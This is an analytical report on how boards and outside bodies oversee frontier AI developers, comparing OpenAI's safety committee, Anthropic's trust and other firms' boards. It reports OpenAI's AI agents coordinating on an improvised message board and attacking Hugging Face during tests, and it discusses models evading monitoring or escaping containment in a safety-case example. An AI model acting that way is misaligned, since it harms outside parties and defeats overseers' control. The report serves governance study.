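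OpenAI's promises only partly address this. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide. The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board itself decides who is independent. Sam Altman is the only director who works for the company. Not For Private Gain argues that most of the others have business ties that could affect their judgment when profit and the mission conflict.

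### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

When OpenAI (2024) set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four members and so helped oversee his own decisions. He left that September, when the board gave the committee its present authority. Under the California memorandum, it is a committee of the Foundation and can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

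OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can therefore overrule management's decision that a model is safe to release. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

It is less clear whether the committee could stop a model's training or internal use. The memorandum puts "model development" within the committee's oversight, and the approval right might cover a risky test. But the strongest measure listed in the memorandum is halting a release, and OpenAI hasn't published the contract. This matters because models can do harm before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

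The committee has used some of its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had twice formally asked the company to delay models. He said its requests for more data before a final review had also led to delays on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that Kolter reported no resistance from the company.

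This is rare direct evidence of outside directors limiting risk, and not just protecting shareholder value. The delays caused by questions are interesting because Gregor and Michaeli's model predicts that a board that is hard to convince gets better information. But the testimony comes from the committee's own chair, who doesn't say what worried the committee or whether the delays made any AI model safer. A committee could also avoid resistance by asking for very little.

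### What the committee can see

A director of a Delaware company can normally inspect its records for purposes related to the job. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, so he needs a separate agreement to see the company's information. The memorandum lets him attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything extra they are given on safety.

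These rights prevent the company's directors from keeping him out of a discussion, but they don't help if management hasn't told the directors. For example, if the company's board hadn't known about ChatGPT's launch, a chair with these rights wouldn't have known about it either.

A broader promise could fill some of the gap. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Few outside directors have such a strong claim on a company's resources. But the Foundation has to know what to ask for, and most of the directors who would settle a dispute also sit on the company's board.

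Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are all part-time. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That answer is a reasonable description of who employs the researchers, but it is less reassuring about whether the committee has help checking their work.

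The Hugging Face attack shows why this help could matter. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's AI agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May 2026. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the server and restarted its cybersecurity tests three days later.

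Each of these decisions concerned safety, and none involved a release. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but it hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee couldn't have used its power to intervene if it didn't know about them, and if it did know, one would want to know why the tests continued.

### AI researchers and bankers

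Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When he joined the board in 2024, OpenAI said his research was mainly about AI safety, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and the robustness of models. He can therefore judge a technical argument without relying on the company to explain it. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee in June 2024. OpenAI (2024) appointed him for his expertise in cybersecurity.

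In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, would join its board and the safety committee, and attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment strengthened the committee's technical expertise. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and remains a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In that job, he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models, so the government loses some of his expertise.

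Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, which he left in April 2024. He has therefore had a formal role in overseeing both companies, and he has worked at one of them.

Christiano left OpenAI about five years ago, so he would pass the NYSE's three-year test on employment. But much of what he knew about OpenAI's projects and people in 2021 must be out of date. After five years, a director would have about 37% of such knowledge left at the slower of the two rates of obsolescence used earlier (0.2 a year), and about 8% at the faster (0.5 a year). His understanding of the field has probably lasted better. He contributed to early work on training models with human feedback, a method developers still use, and he presumably knows many of the people he would need to question.

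Industry ties can make a director too sympathetic, as Wang and colleagues' idea of "compromised monitors" suggests. Christiano's public position makes this less worrying in his case. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He also wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

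Christiano's views give him a strong reason to investigate, as the antagonistic director has in Baldenius and colleagues' model, but managers might be more careful about what they tell him. He can vote on the Foundation's board, but can only listen and speak at meetings of the company's board. The memorandum guarantees information and access to meetings only for the committee's chair, so Christiano's access to the company's papers may depend on terms that OpenAI hasn't published.

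OpenAI also promised to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. His appointment clearly meets the version of this promise in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which calls for at least two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Read strictly, "current" could mean already on the board in October 2025. A looser reading that allows later appointees seems more sensible, since a new director with no history on the company's board is probably more independent of it.

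Two months earlier, OpenAI had added directors with a very different kind of knowledge, gained from running banks. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that David Vélez, who founded and runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the custody bank BNY, joined both boards. Taylor said their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses. OpenAI announced the appointments on 21 July, the same day it disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face.

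Bankers know how to run a closely regulated business and how to deal with investors, which will be useful if OpenAI sells shares to the public. Walker wanted more bankers on banks' boards because they understood banking. At an AI company, their expertise is general and gives them little obvious advantage in questioning a safety test.

Not For Private Gain also notes that both men's companies are prominent OpenAI customers, profiled on OpenAI's website. A chief executive whose company depends on OpenAI's models could be reluctant to delay the next model. But the relationship needn't make either director less willing to challenge management, and a large customer might be the first to complain about an unsafe product.

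In its earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the same campaign, Not For Private Gain, called the overall structure a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, mainly because of the mission-only duty and the power to halt releases. Its later complaints are mostly about whether anyone is using these powers well. When the Foundation appointed Christiano, it replied to such doubts only in general terms, writing that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

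### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic gives outsiders power mainly through the choice of directors. It went public in November 2026, when investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). Those investors have almost no say in running the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
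|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
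| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five members, none of whom has a financial stake in the company. Stokel-Walker reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The general vote decides the other three, which in practice gives those seats to the founders. The founders' share of the votes is much larger than their stake in the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns only about 2%.

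Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which would be worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that, which would still leave about $4 billion. The founders can keep the controlling vote even after giving those shares away. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, their votes are cast the way public shareholders voted. They lose the controlling vote once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

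A trust-elected majority can still lose to management. Suppose the three directors the founders elect always side with management, and each of the trust's four directors has a 90% chance of opposing a dangerous project. All four must vote against the project to block it. If they decide independently, the chance that they all do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The trust can replace a director it is unhappy with, but that may come too late to affect the decision.

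*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's trust at first had the right to elect only a few directors, and that the number grew. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined.

### What the trustees know

When it set up the trust, Anthropic argued that an ordinary public benefit corporation lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Trustees who own no shares can choose directors without thinking about the share price. Walker, by contrast, left bank directors accountable to shareholders.

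The prospectus calls for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. As of late October 2026, the trust had four members:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in mid-2026;
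- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October.

None of the current trustees has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust lost an AI safety specialist when Christiano left, and the empty fifth seat would be an obvious place for another.

Stubbs comes closest on technical ability. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, served as Harvard's dean of science, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. He uses AI tools daily and has written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted research. An experienced scientist who has never trained a model could still spot weaknesses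 like those METR found in Anthropic's staff survey.

But trustees mainly choose directors, which takes less technical knowledge than deciding whether a particular model is safe. Kahn reports that they also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks. They aren't directors, so they don't automatically have a director's right to inspect the company's records. The trust's original terms require Anthropic to notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

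The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. The founders' influence has probably faded, since under the original terms existing trustees elect new ones, and only Shah remains from the first group. However, the trustees may choose successors who think as they do.

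Trustees can also take jobs at the company. Kahn reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a ban on owning shares does little to protect a trustee's independence if she hopes to become an executive later. The NYSE's rules have the same problem.

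### Risk oversight in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. When the company published its prospectus, the committee's members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings was the lead independent director.

Narasimhan's experience is relevant, as the earlier comparisons with drug companies suggest. He knows how a business tests a product that might hurt people and deals with a regulator that can reject it. Anthropic's announcement of his appointment made a similar point about getting new technology to people safely. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so even if they ask good general questions, they may need help judging the answers.

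Anthropic's board gets its technical knowledge mainly from inside directors. Dario Amodei is an AI researcher, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs the board. They can quickly explain the research to the other directors. The models of Raheja and of Harris and Raviv support this arrangement for firms that outsiders struggle to understand. But those models are about shareholder value, and the directors who explain a risk to Anthropic's board also run the company that is taking it.

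Daniela Amodei also sits on the nominations and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that work, but it exempts a "controlled company", where one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The trust was meant to make the board more independent, but it has also allowed the company to put an executive on a committee that would otherwise exclude her. The effect may be small, since the trust chooses its own four directors.

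The prospectus gives less detail about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on this. The directors could presumably intervene anyway, because a board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. But dismissing a chief executive is a drastic way to delay a release by two weeks, and a committee is more likely to use a clear right to ask for a delay.

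Anthropic's directors also have a different duty from OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director who voted to accept a small danger in return for a large profit could say she had balanced all three. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) makes a related criticism that the filing gives the company "wiggle room" on its promise.

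Anthropic declined to comment on Reuters' report about the prospectus, but in the filing it defends the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is a fairly strong argument about knowledge, because few people understand the company's research as well as they do. It is a weaker argument for giving them control, since an independent board might need to restrain them.

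### Could anyone overrule the trust?

The trust's power is limited. In 2023, its designers explained on the Harvard forum that a supermajority of shareholders could amend it, as a failsafe to protect investors. The listing changed who holds the decisive votes. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees agree with them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier reported that employees' special shares would break ties on some issues.

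Employees are in some ways well suited to this role because they have more firm-specific knowledge than any other group of voters, and some will know about a hazard before the trustees do. But they report to the founders, and their pay may depend on the company's success. In 2023, OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive against the board.

That crisis has also made some people doubt whether outsiders can use such powers effectively. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard paper arguing that the directors who dismissed Altman harmed investors and the mission they were supposed to protect. The case shows that a legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use when staff and investors can leave with him. Kolter's testimony suggests that some smaller interventions succeed, and the case doesn't show otherwise.

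There is no comparable public record of Anthropic's trust forcing a decision on management. The trust may have had no reason to, or it may persuade managers privately, so outsiders cannot tell how it would act in a serious disagreement. The trust's influence will grow if the founders leave, because their controlling vote will disappear. Reuters reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make a sudden takeover harder.

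### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The other large American developers rely on more ordinary boards. Shareholders elect all the directors of Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta, and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI). But founders control the vote at each company through shares with extra voting power (Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Elon Musk at SpaceX). No separate body with a public mission appoints their directors, and none of the three companies is known to have given outside directors a specific veto over AI releases like the one at OpenAI.

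Their directors may also have less time for AI. An Alphabet director has to oversee advertising and cloud computing as well, and a SpaceX director has to oversee rockets. If a director gives a company 36 days a year and AI takes up a third of the board's work, the director has 12 days a year for AI.

Founders' control has not necessarily hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not have caused the difference, because investors may accept weak voting rights mainly from companies that already look promising. The figures also measure only shareholder returns, and a founder who can ignore investors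 is free to be either more careful or more reckless than they would like.

The table compares the arrangements as of December 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation appoints all of them, though most of its own directors sit on both boards | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the other three | Shareholders, with founders controlling the vote |
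| Where the AI knowledge is | Outside researchers on the safety committee, and management | Mainly the founders on the board; the trustees are generalists and a physicist | Mainly management |
| What outsiders may see | The committee's chair can attend company board meetings and receives directors' papers; the Foundation can claim staff and resources | Directors can inspect company records; trustees rely on separate terms | Directors can inspect company records |
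| What outsiders can stop | The committee can halt a release; its power over training and internal tests is unclear | The board can overrule management, and the trust can replace four directors; Frazier saw no explicit rule on releases | The board can overrule management, but founders can replace directors |
| Known use of the power | Two formal requests for delay, according to Kolter | No public case of the trust overruling management | No comparable separate power |
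| Main criticism | Overlapping boards and no known oversight staff | Founders' role in choosing the first trustees, and little AI safety expertise on the trust | Founders can outvote everyone else |

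## How can an independent board oversee AI research it cannot easily follow?

A frontier AI company should probably keep its board independent and give it information that doesn't have to pass through the chief executive. The friendly-board model implies that the company should instead give up some of that independence so that the chief executive will tell directors more. But the model includes only shareholders' losses, and people outside the company could bear most of the harm from a serious AI accident. Some ways of getting information to the board without going through the chief executive now exist, at least on paper, though management can still filter all of them to some extent.

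### What the friendly-board model implies

At a frontier AI company, the chance that only the chief executive has the information (c) must often be close to 1, because little of the evidence is public and outsiders need a long time to understand it. Shareholders then want a friendly board unless the chief executive cares little about being in charge, and founders who keep a controlling vote presumably care a lot.

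A friendly board can be better for shareholders but worse overall once harm to other people counts. In the earlier case, her bias, g, is 0.2, her private benefits of control, b, are 2, and only she has the information. A friendly board then saves shareholders about 0.023 compared with a fully independent one, but takes control about 2.1 percentage points less often. If a project does harm h to outsiders whenever she gets her way, and none if the board takes control, the independent board is better overall once h is above 0.023 ÷ 0.021, or about 1.1.

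That is about eleven times shareholders' own expected loss under the friendly board. In the earlier example of a $20 billion accident at a $1 billion company, other people's expected loss was 19 times shareholders'. But the calculation is biased toward the independent board, because it assumes that directors who know nothing will still prevent the harm when they step in.

If her bias is only 0.05 and b is 10, the friendly board steps in more often, so it is also better for outsiders. But the independent board can do better than the friendly one if directors have another way to get the information, which lowers c.

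| | g = 0.05, b = 10 | g = 0.2, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A fully independent board takes control more often than the friendly one | if c is below about 67% | at any c |
| Shareholders prefer the fully independent board | if c is below about 0.3% | if c is below about 26% |

In the small-bias case, an independent board that can find out the facts for itself one time in three is as likely to step in as the friendly board. Shareholders would still prefer the friendly board, because they lose a lot whenever the chief executive goes without advice. So people worried about risk have reason to favor an independent board at a much lower level of information than people worried about the share price do.

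### Does information follow independence?

Adams and Ferreira point out that making boards more independent isn't enough if directors don't also get better access to information. Independent directors may gain that access after they join the board.

Armstrong, Core and Guay tested this in *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?* (2012), a draft of a study they published in 2014. They used the stock exchange rules that required boards to have a majority of independent directors. About 30% of their 1,892 firms lacked that majority in 2000. Over the next four years, those firms raised their average share of independent directors by 43%, while the others didn't raise theirs.

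They measured information asymmetry through the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell a share. Dealers widen the gap when they fear that some traders are better informed, and this part of the spread generally shrank at firms that had to add independent directors. Those firms' managers also published more frequent and more precise forecasts, and institutions came to own more of their shares. The new directors may have insisted on better information, or managers may have disclosed more to recruit them.

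Armstrong and colleagues found only modest signs, in two of their eight measures, that there was little improvement where information was hard to obtain, a pattern that Duchin and colleagues' work might lead one to expect. Entrenched managers were a bigger problem. Where insiders owned a lot of the shares, or the current chief executive had been in office when many of the independent directors joined, forecasts became rarer and less precise after the board grew more independent. The other measures showed no such reversal.

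Founder-controlled AI companies look more like the entrenched firms than the average one. The study measures what investors know about a company's finances, and a firm can publish excellent earnings forecasts without telling its directors about a failed safety test. It also relies on the same period of reform as the work that Atanasov and Black criticised. An AI company's board would be unwise to assume that independence alone will make it well informed.

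### Auditors who work for the board

In the United States, Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act puts a company's independent audit committee in charge of hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The committee must set up a way for employees to report accounting concerns anonymously, and it can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Directors could have similar powers over AI safety, but Section 301 covers only accounting and auditing.

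A board could also use a permanent internal audit team. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, has argued that frontier AI developers need one that is separate from senior management and reports to the board on whether the company's risk controls work. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to make someone responsible for giving the board, or another suitable independent body, assurance about the company's risk controls. An internal audit team or its equivalent should support that person.

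Such a team could check far more than part-time directors can. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Five auditors working 46 weeks a year could complete about eight studies that size, and would already know the company's systems when they began each one.

But the auditors would still be employees, and they would have reason to soften their findings if the chief executive set their budget or decided on their promotions. Walker wanted a bank's chief risk officer to be dismissed only with the board's agreement. The head of audit at an AI company would need the same protection, and a budget set by the board. Recruitment is harder to fix, because most people who can judge a training run would like to work on one, and an auditor who hopes to join a research team next year may not want to delay its project.

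### Staff who go to directors

In October 2026, Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. Directors therefore heard from people who had worked on the company's hardest safety problems, but only after their dismissal.

According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said it had dismissed the researchers for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers deny that their dealings with outside groups went beyond their jobs. They write that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, and that Korbak tried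 to follow the policies in place at the time.

Wang says she had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, that IT failed to remove her access when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni says he was working with board members and senior executives on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary with two co-authors who are also critical of OpenAI, reports Balesni's claim that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

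The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has good reason to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, and it may know things it can't publish. But employees can't tell from its statement exactly what the three did wrong, so some will avoid conversations that the company would have allowed. Balesni's case is the most worrying for a board, since by his account he was already talking to directors and that didn't protect him.

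The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Written rules would take little effort, and they would also help directors if they allowed any employee to approach the committee without telling a manager. The committee could also review the dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect. Management could still remove people who leak secrets, but it would have to show independent directors the evidence.

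Employees have more legal protection if they report to directors than if they go to the press. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who says California generally protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their own company, but not those who tell private groups or the press. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company, so OpenAI should say explicitly that telling the committee counts as an internal report.

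California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives employees another way to bring safety concerns to the board. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. At least once a quarter, the company must share each new report and its response with all officers and directors except those accused in it.

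This is close to the forced disclosure that the friendly-board model rules out, but it has gaps. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring might not have been sure that their concern met this threshold. A report could also wait up to three months, which is too long if the test it concerns starts tomorrow. And if only four people know about a problem, it may be easy to work out who reported it anonymously.

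### Outside evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Later that month, the company signed a White House accord that, according to Koch, committed AI developers to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would send people to work inside the company.

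Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. If they work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, nearly four times what METR spent on its study of Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and will set its own priorities within that run.

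Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has much less access than an OpenAI employee during its six-week project. The announcement calls the terms "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for redactions before Transluce publishes, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

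Limits on what Transluce can publish matter much less to a board than limits on what it can see. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so the directors may learn things the public won't. It can also take a dispute straight to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve it. But Transluce can't tell the directors about a document OpenAI never let it see. It plans to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so the committee would know where to look next.

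Access to employees is the weakest part of OpenAI's arrangements with outside evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Someone who wants to report a manager is unlikely to use a route that alerts the company first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluating organisations seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

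Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects the company from rumours, but it means the public may not hear what employees know best. The committee should make sure it hears the same material without waiting for OpenAI to confirm it.

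The four organisations also have different roles. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers so that they can make improvements. In the two-tier model's terms, Goodfire is closer to an adviser, while Transluce, which can communicate directly with the committee, is closer to a monitor. OpenAI's researchers may well be more candid with Goodfire for that reason. Directors shouldn't count Goodfire as a check on management, however useful its work turns out to be.

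All four are there because OpenAI invited them, and it could later decide not to invite them again. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The safety committee could reduce these problems by hiring the evaluators itself, as an audit committee hires an auditor. It would then choose the questions, and an evaluator hoping for another contract would need to please the committee rather than the people whose work it was checking. The Foundation's right of access to the company's staff, research and models gives it a good basis for asking for this arrangement.

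### Written safety cases

These people will produce more material than a part-time director can read. A safety case can help by setting out the company's argument that a system is safe enough, with the evidence for each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes this from a company's general safety policy, which covers the whole organisation rather than one system. The paper suggests that developers could use safety cases for major internal decisions, such as whether to release a model, and that writing the argument down makes its weak points easier to find.

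Suppose a company wants to let its staff use a new model, and its safety case rests on three estimates. In any month there is a 5% chance that the model will try to get round its restrictions, monitoring will miss 10% of such attempts, and the protected computer environment will fail to contain 2% of the attempts that monitoring misses. Multiplying these gives a one in 10,000 chance of an escape in a given month. A director who knows nothing about training can still ask what happens if the model learns to hide its intentions from the monitor. If monitoring then missed every attempt, the chance would rise to one in 1,000. The director now knows that the argument depends heavily on monitoring, and can ask an outside evaluator to attack it.

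OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, well before the model's release. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned. This is a fair description of the difficulty, but it means that a document titled "safety case" may fall well short of what an aircraft engineer would accept. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes borrowing more from those established fields, and works through an example covering two hazards: models that help people make weapons of mass destruction, and models that pretend to share their developers' aims.

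OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's staff, and release. The company reviews a model before it moves to the next stage. According to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

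The automatic stop may be the most useful of these for a board. In Baldenius and colleagues' model of commitment, binding rules work only if the board can verify them, and it is fairly simple to verify whether an AI model reached the internet. Directors could ask for a log of each time this happened and have an auditor check it. The 35-second halt, by contrast, depends on someone deciding to use it. When OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity in June 2026, they advised against stopping the test, so a faster switch wouldn't have helped.

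Management can still shape a safety case by choosing the claim it has to support. For example, a sound argument that a model is safe to release doesn't cover what the model might do during training. The people writing the case also have a project waiting for approval, so they will naturally look harder for evidence in its favour. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting, the board's committee oversees how the company's leaders respond to the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. If the committee sees only the final version of a safety case, it won't know what the reviewers objected to. It would learn more if it chose the claim in advance and received every written objection along with the case.

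OpenAI says the embedded assessments complement its safety cases, and Apollo's project shows how the two could be used together. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining control and that monitoring would detect reasoning about doing so. A director who received both the company's argument for each claim and Apollo's attempt to refute it could compare management's account with one from outside management.

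### Reports that the law requires

SB 53 and the EU code also call for companies to report to governments in writing. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, including those from its own use of its models. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send that office summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. The EU code asks signatories to report serious incidents, to give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models, and in many cases to have independent outsiders test those models.

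Directors should ask for a copy of everything the company sends to regulators. Managers have more reason to be accurate in these documents because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is little to a company that spends billions on computing.

These documents still leave a lot to management's judgment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies its risk process to released models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around oversight. A director who relied on the legal filings could therefore miss a danger in an unreleased model. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to have independent directors, or any director who could understand the reports that the developer must send them.
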